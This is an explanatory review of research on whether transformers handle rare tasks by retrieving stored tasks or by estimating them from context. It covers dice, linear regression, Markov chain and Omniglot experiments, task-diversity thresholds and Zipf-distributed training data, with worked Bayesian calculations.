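# Whether transformers learn rare tasks in context or memorise them

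## Rare tasks and the ways a transformer can handle them

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or any other symbols) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until these probabilities fit a large body of sequences. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the context (the tokens in the prompt) changes from one use to the next.

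A network can pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Given a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, a language model will usually produce the French for it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, named this ability in-context learning. A footnote in the paper explains that the term leaves open whether the model learns the task from scratch from the examples or recognises something from its training.

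The difference matters most for rare tasks. Training data often contains a few very common tasks and many rare ones. A transformer could store in its weights either each rare task or one procedure that works out any such task from the examples in the prompt. With such a procedure, it would not need to store the rare tasks, and it might do just as well on tasks absent from training.

### A task as a hidden rule

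Researchers mostly study this with synthetic data because it lets them choose the tasks. A task here is the hidden rule that generates a sequence. To make a training sequence, the experimenter draws a task from a fixed pool, uses it to generate tokens, and gives the model the tokens without identifying the task. For example, the pool might be a bag of loaded dice, where each die's bias is a task. The experimenter draws a die, rolls it about a hundred times and records the results. To predict the next roll well, a model must infer something about the die's bias from the earlier rolls.

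Suppose three common dice each generate 30% of the training sequences, and N rare dice split the other 10% equally. With N = 1,000, a million sequences contain about 300,000 from each common die and about 100 from each rare die. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) uses this mixture in an experiment, with N ranging from 0 to 1,024.

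At 128 rolls per sequence, the length Yan and colleagues used, a hundred appearances give 12,800 rolls. Pooled together, these are enough to estimate the probability of each face to within about a percentage point. But the model sees them scattered through a million sequences, with no label to show which sequences came from the same die. To memorise the dice, it would also have to store a thousand separate biases of five free numbers each. Raising N increases the number of tasks and also reduces the data for each, since with N = 10 each rare die would appear about 10,000 times.

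### The parts of the network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, briefly describe how a transformer works. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through the layers along a path called the residual stream, and each block reads from the stream and adds its result to it. The hidden state at a given position and layer is the contents of the stream at that point.

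Each layer has an attention block and a feedforward block (also called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP). Attention compares the vector at one position with those at other positions and brings over information from the ones that match. In a language model, it can't use later positions. The feedforward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. For the dice, attention could average over all earlier rolls to get the frequency of each face. A feedforward block could turn those frequencies directly into a prediction, or use them to look up a die whose bias the weights encode.

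### Retrieval, estimation from context and in-weights recall

Those two uses of the face frequencies are different behaviours, and the literature often runs them together under one name.

Retrieval means using the examples in the prompt to identify which stored task is in play, then predicting with that task. The ideal version is Bayes' rule. Each stored die k starts with a weight πₖ equal to its share of the training data, and every roll multiplies this weight by the probability that die k gives to the face that came up. The prediction is the average of the stored dice under the resulting weights αₖ, rescaled to sum to one:

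P(next roll = a) = Σₖ αₖ pₖ(a), where αₖ ∝ πₖ × pₖ(s₁) × pₖ(s₂) × … × pₖ(sₜ)

Consider a simplified mixture with only two stored dice: a common, fair die with 30% of the data, and a rare die with 10% (so N = 1) that lands on six half the time and on each other face one time in ten. Before any rolls, the odds are 3 to 1 for the fair die. Each six triples the odds in favour of the rare die, since 1/2 is three times 1/6, and each other face multiplies them by 0.6. After ten rolls with five sixes, the odds are about 6 to 1 for the rare die, and ideal retrieval gives another six a probability of about 45%.

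Estimation from context works the task out from the prompt alone, with no stored copy of it. For dice this amounts to counting. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the best prediction for a face is

(times the face has come up + 1) / (rolls so far + 6)

which gives a six 6/16, or 37.5%, after the same ten rolls. The weights hold the counting procedure and no particular die. Retrieval came closer to the true 50% here, and it has a general advantage on tasks that the model has stored. Gibson and colleagues note that identifying a known rule takes a shorter sequence than estimating one, at the price of encoding every rule in the network's parameters.

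In-weights recall means answering from the weights when the prompt gives no helpful examples. A language model does this when it completes "The capital of France is". Recall needs a cue in the prompt that leads to the stored answer. The dice example has no such cue because the dice in the bag are unnamed, so before seeing any rolls the model can only predict the average over the dice. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, use the term in-weights learning and contrast it with in-context learning.

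Retrieval involves both memorisation and in-context learning, because the model needs the stored task and the examples. Brown and colleagues defined in-context learning broadly enough to cover both retrieval and estimation. Memorising a task also differs from memorising a text, since a network can identify a stored die from a run of rolls that never occurred in training.

| Behaviour | What the weights hold | What the prompt must supply | Result on an unseen task | Name in the literature |
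|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Each task | Examples that identify the task | Prediction from the best-fitting stored tasks | "Memorization" in Gibson and colleagues, "Bayesian task retrieval" in Yan and colleagues |
| Estimation from context | A general procedure | Examples from which to work the task out | Good, if the procedure suits the task | "Generalization" in Gibson and colleagues, "extrapolative task learning" in Yan and colleagues |
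| In-weights recall | Each answer | A cue that leads to the answer | No stored answer to give | "In-weights learning" in Chan and colleagues |

One network may be able to handle rare tasks in more than one of these ways. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, model this as a gate that selects between a predictor that uses the weights and one that uses the context. They report that fine-tuning a full language model on different collections of prompts can produce similar in-context or in-weight behaviour.

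An earlier attempt to separate the components of in-context learning shows why the distinction is hard to test in real language models. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) gave 16 classification datasets to models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, all now several generations old. In one condition, they assigned the labels in the examples at random, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". The model could still recognise from the reviews and the label words that the task was sentiment classification, but the pairing of reviews with labels gave it no useful information. In another condition, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as numbers, reassigned for each prompt, so that only the pairing could help.

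With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models and prompts grew. With eight examples, even the smallest models (350 million parameters) beat chance, by around 10 points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT. With arbitrary symbols, accuracy rose with model size and the number of examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models that Pan and colleagues tested needed only 16 examples to match their performance with the true labels.

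These two conditions do not correspond exactly to retrieval and estimation. The first is narrower than retrieval, because random labels remove the information in the actual pairs. A model may well use that information to retrieve a stored mapping, just as it uses the actual rolls to retrieve a die. The second condition does not rule out stored tasks either. Pan and colleagues concede that a model may handle the new symbols by linking them to concepts from its training, which would be a more elaborate form of recognition. The experiment shows that large models use the pairing, but no one can determine whether they also have a stored copy of the task without knowing which tasks the training text contained.

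### Four test beds

Synthetic data removes that obstacle because the experimenter has a full list of the training tasks. The experimenter can usually calculate what ideal retrieval and ideal estimation would each predict, then measure which prediction the model's output is closer to. The drawback is that the models are tiny and the tasks artificial. The dice model of Yan and colleagues, for example, has six layers and trains in about ten minutes on one graphics card.

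Biased dice are the simplest case. Yan and colleagues draw the six face probabilities of each die uniformly from all possible biases. The order of the rolls carries no information, so a predictor needs only the count of each face.

In linear regression, the hidden rule is a vector of coefficients w. The prompt gives pairs of an input x and an output y = w·x + noise, and the model must predict y for a further x. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used eight coefficients and up to 16 pairs. Ideal retrieval averages the stored vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs so far. This is called the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. Ideal estimation is ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients. With the inputs stacked in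 a matrix X, the outputs in a vector y, and noise variance σ², it gives w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

A Markov chain generates a sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the current one. Each task is a table of these transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues use ten symbols, draw a set of tables once and hold them fixed during training. To estimate a table from context, a model has to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count which symbols followed them, so the order of the sequence matters, unlike with dice.

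Chan and colleagues train transformers on image-label sequences built from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets with 20 drawings of each. The model sees eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image to label. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorise the label or copy it from the context when the character appears there. To test in-context learning, the experimenters show characters that were not in the training data and randomly reassign the labels 0 and 1 for every sequence, so guessing is right half the time. To test in-weights recall, they ask about a trained character that is missing from the context, so guessing is right about 1 time in 1,600. They can also vary how skewed the character frequencies are (a Zipf distribution) and how much a character clusters within one sequence (burstiness).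 The model stores a link between a character and a label here, rather than a rule that generates a whole sequence, so the results carry over to the dice only by analogy.

### Telling storing from estimating

A model that retrieves and a model that estimates can both do well on the training tasks, but they differ on a task that neither was trained on. The two stored dice from earlier were a fair one and one that favours six. Now a new die lands on one in half of its rolls, and ten rolls give five ones, one six and four other faces. Ideal retrieval compares the two stored dice and arrives at odds of about 100 to 1 for the fair one, so it gives a one a probability of about 17%. Counting gives 37.5%. After a thousand rolls, counting is very close to the true 50%, while retrieval stays at 17% however much data is added.

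The standard test is therefore to draw new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks and measure how well the model does on them. Because the possible biases form a continuum, a new task will almost never match a stored one. Yan and colleagues, Gibson and colleagues, and Raventós and colleagues all use some version of this test.

The test is less informative when the model has stored many tasks. If it has stored a thousand dice, most new dice will be fairly close to one of them and closer still to a blend of several. Raventós and colleagues find that dMMSE itself approaches ridge regression as the number of stored tasks grows, though more slowly when each task has more coefficients. A good score on fresh tasks is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of estimation. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the model's predictions with those of both ideal predictors where the two still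 differ. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) makes this comparison on training tasks, for regression and for a balls-and-urns task much like the dice.

### Three senses of out-of-distribution

Many papers call an unseen task out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning outside what training covered. The label stretches over three quite different situations.

The easiest kind of new task is another draw from the same family, such as a new die from the distribution that supplied the training dice. A harder case is a task from an untrained region of the family. Suppose every training die landed on six less than a third of the time, and the test die does so nine times in ten. The counting formula would still work, but a transformer has only learned an approximation to it from less biased dice. The hardest case is a task from another family, such as a die that never shows the same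 face twice in a row. Counting is the wrong procedure here, because it keeps giving the last face about a one in six chance of coming up again, however many rolls are counted.

Yan and colleagues use the term for newly drawn tasks in their dice, regression and Markov-chain experiments. With pretrained language models, they use it for word tasks, such as English-to-French translation, in which the input word or the answer has been altered in an unnatural way. A model could easily succeed with a newly drawn die but fail at the altered translation.

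## How the number of tasks decides between storing and estimating

For dice and regression, retrieval and estimation from context both follow from Bayes' rule. They differ in the prior, which is the probability of each task before any evidence. Retrieval uses the training pool as its prior, so only the dice in the pool are possible. Estimation uses the whole family from which the experimenter drew the pool, so any bias is possible. With three dice in the pool, the two priors are very different. With enough dice, they become hard to tell apart, and it hardly matters which one a network uses.

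### One rule with two priors

Ideal retrieval, as before, averages the stored dice, weighting each by its share of the training data times the probability that it gives to the rolls so far. Write c(a) for the number of times face a has come up in n rolls. For a die with face probabilities p(a), the probability of those rolls is the product of p(a)^c(a) over the six faces. For ideal estimation, an integral over all possible biases, each equally likely, replaces the sum over stored dice, and the result is the counting formula:

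P(next roll = a) = ∫ p(a) × p(1)^c(1) × … × p(6)^c(6) dp ÷ ∫ p(1)^c(1) × … × p(6)^c(6) dp = (c(a) + 1) / (n + 6)

The last step uses the standard result that, up to a constant, the second integral equals c(1)! × … × c(6)! / (n + 5)!. The first is the same integral with one more roll of face a, which multiplies the numerator by c(a) + 1 and the denominator by n + 6. The answer doesn't depend on any individual die, and the prior only adds one imaginary roll of each face to the counts.

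Regression works the same way. Given pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with noise variance σ², a coefficient vector w has a likelihood proportional to exp(−Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / 2σ²). If the pool holds M equally common vectors, dMMSE, the ideal retrieval predictor, averages them by likelihood:

ŵ = Σₖ αₖ wₖ, where αₖ ∝ exp(−Σᵢ(yᵢ − wₖ·xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

If the prior is instead a standard normal distribution over all vectors, it multiplies the likelihood by exp(−|w|²/2). The product is a bell curve in w. Its mean is at its peak, so the best estimate is the w that minimises Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + σ²|w|². Setting the derivative to zero gives the ridge regression formula.

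### What storing a rare die is worth

We can use the dice to calculate how much a network gains by storing one particular task. The mixture from before has three common dice at 30% each and N = 1,000 rare dice sharing 10%, so each rare die has a share of 0.0001. The training loss on a roll is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the face that came up. It is measured in nats, and a lead of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

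Before any rolls, a common die is 3,000 times as likely as a particular rare one, a gap of ln 3,000 = 8.0 nats in log probability. Suppose the rare die is being rolled. If all biases are equally likely, predicting a die with its own probabilities gives an average loss of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 1.45 nats per roll, while predicting it with the probabilities of another random die gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28 nats. The difference is 5/6 of a nat per roll, so it takes about ten rolls to close the 8-nat gap.

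That is an average over pairs of dice, and similar dice take longer. If a rare die lands on six half the time and the common die is fair, each roll favours the rare die by only 0.29 nats on average, so it would need 27 rolls to become as probable as the common one. Picking one die out of 1,000 equally likely ones is harder, because the rolls must supply ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats of information about which die it is. That information grows only logarithmically, because each roll adds less than the one before. It comes to about 5.2 nats after 50 rolls, enough to narrow 1,000 dice down to about six, and reaches 6.9 nats at around roll 110, near the end of the 128-roll sequences that Yan and colleagues used.

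Counting already predicts well. Estimating a free number from n observations adds roughly 1/(2n) nats of loss per prediction, and a die has five free numbers. After 50 rolls, counting therefore loses about 5/100 = 0.05 nats per roll compared with knowing the die exactly. (The formula is an approximation for large n, and the exact average is 0.043.) Storing a rare die can at best remove this loss on the 0.01% of sequences that come from that die, which lowers the average loss by 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005 nats per roll. The actual gain is smaller, because this figure assumes that the die can be identified after 50 rolls, and 5.2 nats are not enough for that.

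Storing a common die removes the same loss on 30% of sequences, so it lowers the average loss 3,000 times as much as storing a rare die. The counting procedure lowers it even more. Without counting, a network that had stored only the common dice could do little better on an unfamiliar die than guess 1/6 for each face, which adds 0.34 nats per roll to the loss. At the fiftieth roll, counting reduces this to 0.043 nats on the 10% of sequences that use rare dice, a gain of about 0.03 nats when averaged over all sequences. A network without counting would have to store nearly 900 rare dice, and recognise each of them perfectly, to gain as much.

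With N = 10, each rare die has a share of 1%, so storing it is worth up to 0.0005 nats. Identifying it takes only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of information, or about eleven rolls. A larger N lowers the value of storing each die and makes the dice harder to tell apart.

A predictor can also combine the two approaches, storing the three common dice and treating any other die as a fresh draw from the family. At the fiftieth roll it falls short of perfect knowledge by at most 0.1 × 0.043, or about 0.004 nats, on the rare sequences, and it needs no entry for any rare die. Transformers can learn mixed predictors of this kind. For *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) trained one on regression tasks drawn equally from two families. The first of ten coefficients was always 3 in one family and always −3 in the other, and the remaining nine varied freely. The transformer's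 errors, and the coefficient vectors worked out from its predictions, matched those of the exact Bayesian predictor for the mixture almost perfectly at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues argue that such a network need not identify the family before solving the problem, since a single weighted average does both.

### The puzzle

The training sequences come from 1,003 dice, so Bayes' rule with exactly those dice as the prior still has the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach on them. It beats counting by very little. In regression, dMMSE is likewise the ideal predictor for the training pool at every M, and ridge regression is always slightly worse. A network trained only to reduce its training loss, with enough weights and enough data, should therefore end up storing every task.

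With enough tasks in the pool, trained networks do not reach the stored solution. They settle on something close to the predictor for the whole family, although nothing in the training objective refers to tasks outside the pool. The stored solution offers a gain of only five millionths of a nat, so it is plausible that training does not reach it. Longer training might eventually do so, but this has to be tested by experiment.

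### The regression experiment

Raventós and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They drew M coefficient vectors from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed throughout training. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, chosen with equal probability so that no task was more common than another, along with fresh inputs and fresh noise. Task diversity here is the number M, which they raised as high as 2²⁰, about a million.

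Their base model has eight layers and 128-dimensional hidden states, and a smaller one has four layers and 64 dimensions. The base model trained on 128 million sequences (500,000 steps of 256 sequences), whatever the number of tasks, M. Each task therefore appeared two million times when there were 64 tasks and about 3,900 times when there were 32,768.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the base model's error on those tasks closely tracked that of dMMSE, the Bayes-optimal estimator, which has the lowest possible error. The model did badly on new task vectors from the same normal distribution. Above 64 tasks, it began to move from dMMSE towards ridge regression. It did much better than dMMSE on new tasks but somewhat worse on the training tasks, even though training was supposed to minimise error on the training tasks.

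A gradual drift of this kind may only mean that the model hadn't seen enough of each task to store it, because with a fixed budget of sequences, more tasks mean fewer sequences for each. If so, more data per task should move the model back towards dMMSE at every M. To test this, Raventós and colleagues held M constant and raised the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and then 1,024.

Below a certain number of tasks, the extra data moved the model's predictions towards dMMSE and away from ridge regression, as expected. Above that number, it moved them closer to ridge regression, on training tasks as well as new ones. The direction changed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768) for the base model, and between 2¹¹ and 2¹² (2,048 and 4,096) for the small model. Raventós and colleagues call this point the task diversity threshold. The model first departs from dMMSE at a much smaller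 number of tasks.

Doubling the number of steps instead of the sequences per step did not change the threshold. When one was halved and the other doubled, each task still appeared as often as before, and the final models behaved identically.

Small models trained on few tasks first approached ridge regression and later turned back towards dMMSE. The turning point came later as the number of tasks, M, grew, roughly in proportion to M^0.47. Models above the threshold might also have turned back with more training, so Raventós and colleagues extended training to two million steps, four times as long as before. Up to 1,024 tasks, the turning points followed the power law. With more tasks, the models were still approaching ridge regression at the end of the run, well past the turning point predicted by the power law. This is good evidence against simple under-training, though a finite run with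 a shrinking learning rate can't rule out a very late turn towards dMMSE.

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether blurred memory could explain the transformer's performance on new tasks. A model that stores 10,000 vectors imprecisely has in effect a smoothed prior, which covers the gaps between tasks and would help on new ones. They gave dMMSE the same advantage by replacing each stored vector with a small normal distribution around it and tuning the width for the best performance on new tasks. The transformer still did better from 2¹³ training tasks onwards. They also tested the transformer on vectors partway between two training vectors, rescaled to a typical length. With 32 training tasks, it did as badly as dMMSE on these intermediate vectors. With 1,024, it beat dMMSE at the midpoint but didn't reach ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression there too.

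Models above the threshold closely resemble models that never see the same task twice. Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of a small model trained on a finite pool of tasks with those of one trained on endless fresh tasks. When the pool held about 2¹³ tasks or more, the averaged model's training loss was nearly as low as that of the two original models. With fewer tasks it was much higher, which suggests that training had reached a different kind of solution. They also replaced the normal distribution of coefficients with a Laplace distribution, which has more values near zero and more extreme ones. Ridge regression is no longer ideal for these tasks, but the threshold again fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, and beyond it more data improved performance on new tasks. The network appears to learn the distribution its tasks were drawn from, which leads to ridge regression when the coefficients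 are normal.

It is less clear what sets the threshold, and the evidence for a storage limit is mixed. By the usual count for this architecture, the base model has about eight times as many weights as the small one, and its threshold is about eight times as high. Making the small model wider or deeper also raised its threshold, but widening the base model made no difference. It is also not obvious that 16,384 tasks are too many to store, since they amount to about 131,000 numbers and the base model has some 1.6 million weights. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold, but the resulting models matched ridge regression less closely. Raventós and colleagues suspect that other, implicit pressures of this sort steer training away from the stored solution. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* centres its explanation on a trade-off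 between fit and complexity.

In further experiments, all with a larger model, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 coefficients, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, so it about doubled each time the dimension doubled. That is much slower than the exponential growth needed to cover the space of possible vectors evenly. With 2²⁰ tasks, dMMSE drifted further from ridge regression as the dimension rose, while the transformer stayed about as close. A network that only interpolated between stored tasks would have drifted as dMMSE did.

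### A version that can be solved exactly

Why would the number of tasks needed grow only in proportion to the dimension? Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, answer this for a stripped-down network. It has one attention layer, without the usual normalisation of attention scores and without a feedforward block. Apart from scaling and one extra term, its prediction for a new input x is

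ŷ = xᵀ Γ × (average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples)

where Γ is a matrix of trained weights. Because each yᵢ is w·xᵢ plus noise, the average of yᵢxᵢ comes close to the covariance matrix of the inputs multiplied by w. A Γ that undoes the covariance recovers w, whatever w may be. The network can therefore estimate from context with a single matrix, and it has nowhere to keep a list of tasks.

Lu and colleagues track the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. This gap is zero for ridge regression because it uses only the prompt. They let the dimension d, the number of tasks k, the number of examples per prompt ℓ and the number of training sequences n grow together, with k/d, ℓ/d and n/d² constant. In this limit the errors have exact formulas. Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the results.

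The formulas become simple when prompts are long and training data plentiful:

gap = (1 − k/d) × (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if k < d, and gap = 0 if k > d

Here ρ is the noise variance and c compares the amount of training data with the length of the prompts. Since k random vectors span only k of the d directions, the first factor, 1 − k/d, is the share of directions in which no training task points. Training gives Γ no useful information about those directions. Once the tasks span the whole space, Γ works for any combination of directions, including tasks that weren't in training. With realistic amounts of data the transition is more gradual, and the gap shrinks in proportion to d/k. dMMSE would do as well only if k were exponentially large in d.

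In this model, the sharp change comes at k = d even though every task has unlimited data. The change depends only on how the number of distinct tasks compares with the dimension of the family.

Lu and colleagues checked the result on small transformers with ordinary attention and feedforward blocks, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. When they plotted the gap against k/d, the three curves coincided, and the gap approached zero somewhat before k = d. This confirms the linear scaling, but it does not explain why Raventós and colleagues found a threshold about 2,000 times the dimension for eight coefficients.

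The two numbers measure different things. The gap closes when performance on new tasks catches up with performance on training tasks. The threshold marks where additional data stops favouring dMMSE, and the model does well on new tasks long before that point. The networks also differ, since those of Lu and colleagues are tiny and train repeatedly on a fixed collection of 10d² sequences, which leaves only a few hundred distinct sequences per task at the transition and little opportunity to store tasks precisely. Lu and colleagues note that language models train on mostly fresh data and that some of their own findings probably won't carry over, in particular an error peak when the number of training sequences is close to the number of weights.

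Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, follow a similar one-layer network through training. Because its prediction is linear in the trainable weights, gradient descent in very small steps obeys a linear equation. With the weights in a vector s, this is

ds/dt = b − As, with the solution s(t) = A⁻¹b + e^(−At) (s(0) − A⁻¹b)

The matrix A and the vector b are averages over the training prompts, and A also includes the weight decay. In each independent direction, the weights approach their final value exponentially, at a rate that A determines. If the prompts contain no information about a direction, only weight decay acts on the weights in that direction.

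Bai and Huang studied a case with ten dimensions, 110 trainable weights and 100 examples per prompt. With 10 training prompts, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 training prompts, both losses fell steadily, and simulations matched the calculated curves. The learned matrix's resemblance to a multiple of the identity matrix, the perfect general solution for long prompts, grew as they added training prompts and then levelled off.

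Bai and Huang describe the change as a transition from memorisation to generalisation driven by task diversity, but each of their training prompts has its own task, so the number of tasks always equals the number of training sequences. A network that fits 110 weights to 10 prompts is overfitting in the ordinary sense, and it has no recurring task to store. When they simplified the model to 100 weights and removed weight decay, the change came only after the number of prompts passed 100, enough to determine every weight. In the terms of Lu and colleagues, this is the condition that n exceed d², which is separate from the condition that k exceed d. Bai and Huang's result explains how a network can fit its prompts while getting worse at new tasks, but it doesn't show whether more tasks or simply more data would fix this.

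### Rarity or sheer number

Every experiment with a uniform pool has the same ambiguity. If M tasks share the training data equally, each gets 1/M of it, so adding tasks also makes each one rarer. The model might then use the estimator because there are many tasks to learn it from, or because each task is too rare to store. This ambiguity also applies to the two thresholds in the number of Markov chains, K₁* and K₂*, that Gibson and colleagues identify.

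In Yan and colleagues' standard runs, the rare tasks, each a die, together make up 10% of the data, and the network moves from retrieval towards estimation as their number grows. When they instead kept the amount of data per rare task constant, they saw no transition over the range they could test. Widening the network from 32 to 512 dimensions or training it for longer only moved the transition to larger numbers of tasks. They conclude that the change is driven by data per task, not by the network's capacity.

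They describe this as consistent with the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, but the agreement is only partial. If only data per task mattered, more training would always favour retrieval, but above the threshold it favoured estimation. In the runs with the small regression model, going from 62,500 to 125,000 sequences per task moved the model further from ridge regression when there were 2,048 tasks, while going from 62,500 to 250,000 moved it closer when there were 4,096.

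The findings may be reconciled if the departure from dMMSE and the threshold are separate events. Between 64 tasks and the threshold, the base model of Raventós and colleagues was already partly estimating, and more data per task pushed it back towards retrieval. Yan and colleagues describe the same behaviour, but their standard experiments stop at 1,024 rare tasks, and the reversal appears only with several thousand. On this reading, a network starts to estimate because it has too little data per task, and more data eventually fails to undo this because there are too many tasks. Nobody has yet tested this directly by extending the experiment with constant data per task well past the threshold in a single setting.

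In the exact theory of Lu and colleagues, the number of tasks also matters because a general procedure needs tasks that point in every direction of the family. No amount of data on a few tasks can make up for missing directions. But the network in their model has nowhere to store tasks, so it can't show when storing would work better. The loss calculation for the dice covers storing, and there rarity matters directly because the value of a stored die is proportional to its share of the data.

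The experiments suggest that training a language model on more text about the same few tasks may not improve its performance on new ones. In the regression experiment, more data on the same tasks made performance on new tasks worse when the number of tasks was below the threshold. No one knows where any real training corpus stands relative to such a threshold. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sort a corpus into tasks, let alone count them. A corpus also differs from their uniform pool because some of its tasks are thousands of times more common than others.

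## Common and rare items in the same training data

Raventós and colleagues gave every regression task the same share of the training data. Natural data is far more uneven. In most languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. This is a Zipf distribution with exponent 1. In general, with K items and exponent α, the item of rank k has the share

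share of item k = k^(−α) / (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + K^(−α))

At α = 0 all shares are equal, and a larger α makes the distribution more skewed. For 12,800 items the formula gives these shares:

| Exponent α | Most common item | Ten most common together | All other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 29% | 71% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

At exponent 1, a few items are common enough for the model to memorise individually, but most of the data comes from the other items. The rarest item makes up about one part in 128,000 of the data.

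### Copying a label or recalling it

Much of the later work on skewed data starts from the Omniglot experiment that Chan and colleagues published in 2022. They trained a 12-layer transformer for 500,000 steps. The model sees eight labelled characters and then a query character, and the loss is computed only on its label for the query.

Chan and colleagues mixed two kinds of training sequence. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight labelled images show the same character as the query, so the model can copy the label. A second character also appears three times, so giving the most frequent label isn't enough. In a non-bursty sequence, the images are a random sample of all the characters. With 1,600 characters, the query's character is among the eight only about 0.5% of the time, so the model can rarely copy the label and must have memorised it instead.

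In a bursty sequence, the model can get the right answer by copying the label from the prompt or by recalling it from training, so the training loss alone can't show which it does. To separate the two, an in-context test uses new characters with random labels, and a second test uses a trained character that is missing from the prompt's examples. The in-context test shows four drawings of each of two new characters and scores only which of the labels 0 and 1 the model prefers. Both labels belonged to other characters during training, which if anything makes the test harder.

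A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened recall, though over long training some models shifted from copying towards recall. Chan and colleagues also made the labels harder to memorise. In one experiment they gave each character several possible labels and kept the label constant only within a sequence. In another they replaced the single image of each character with noisy copies, and then with drawings by 20 different people. Both changes strengthened in-context learning. The second result surprised them because more varied drawings make the whole problem harder, but the variation evidently hampered recall more than copying.

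### More classes, each of them rarer

Chan and colleagues raised the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 while keeping 90% of sequences bursty. In-context learning improved and in-weights recall declined. Both trends continued when they rotated and mirrored the characters to get 12,800 classes. This last result is harder to interpret because some characters look the same after a rotation or a reflection, so the same image can have several labels, which by itself favours in-context learning.

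Going from 100 to 1,600 classes also makes each class appear a sixteenth as often, so recall might have declined only because the model had seen each class too few times. To check this, Chan and colleagues compared the models after equal numbers of exposures to each class. The model with 1,600 classes was still much slower to reach a similar level of recall.

At equal exposures, that model has trained for sixteen times as many steps, so too little training can't be the reason. It may have already learned to copy, which left few errors for recall to correct, or 1,600 labels may be harder to tell apart than 100. The control can't distinguish between these explanations. As in the regression experiments, the number of items mattered as well as the amount of data for each. But the control only concerns recall, so it doesn't show whether in-context learning improved because there were more classes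 or because each one was rarer.

### Why a rare item must also be bursty

Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning needed both bursty sequences and a large number of classes. Rarity alone only makes recall work poorly. Suppose a rare character appears as the query and nowhere else in the sequence. The model gets it wrong, and training adjusts the weights slightly towards the right label for that character. Because nothing in the prompt could have helped, the error does not train the model to use the prompt.

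If the prompt contains three labelled copies of a rare character, the model can answer correctly by copying the label. This works for every rare character, so the small weight changes from thousands of them add up. Common characters can also contribute to copying, but only until the model has memorised their labels.

Rare words in natural text tend to cluster. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) give the example of "burstiness", which appears several times in their paper, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, but not at all in most other documents.

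The dice and regression experiments meet this condition automatically. All the rolls in a sequence come from one die, so even the rarest die appears with plenty of evidence about its bias. Text may not meet it, because a document may contain only one isolated example of a rare task. Such a document gives a model nothing to work the task out from, however many similar documents there are.

### Both abilities in one model

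In all of these experiments the classes were equally common, and no model was good at both copying and recall. Chan and colleagues suspected that a skewed distribution would allow both, because the model would store the common classes in its weights and learn to use the prompt from the many rare ones. They trained models on 12,800 classes whose frequencies followed Zipf distributions with different exponents, again with 90% bursty sequences, and tested recall separately on the ten most common classes and on the rest.

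At exponent 0, the models learned in context but recalled nothing. As the exponent rose, in-context learning declined and recall of the ten most common classes improved. Near exponent 1, the models did well at both. At exponent 3, where three classes make up 97% of the data and the tenth makes up less than 0.1%, recall of the top ten fell again.

Recall of the remaining classes was at chance for every exponent. This is good evidence that the models did not store most of the rare classes, but the group is very broad. At exponent 1, it ranges from the eleventh class, with 0.9% of the data, to classes a thousand times rarer. If the test sampled all 12,790 of them evenly, a model could have stored a few dozen without visibly raising the average. The result therefore doesn't show how common a class has to be before a model stores it.

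In the experiments with equal frequencies, the models copied labels from the prompt about as well for rare training classes as for new ones. Chan and colleagues repeated the in-context test with characters from the training data, again assigning the labels 0 and 1 at random, and accuracy was only slightly higher than for new characters.

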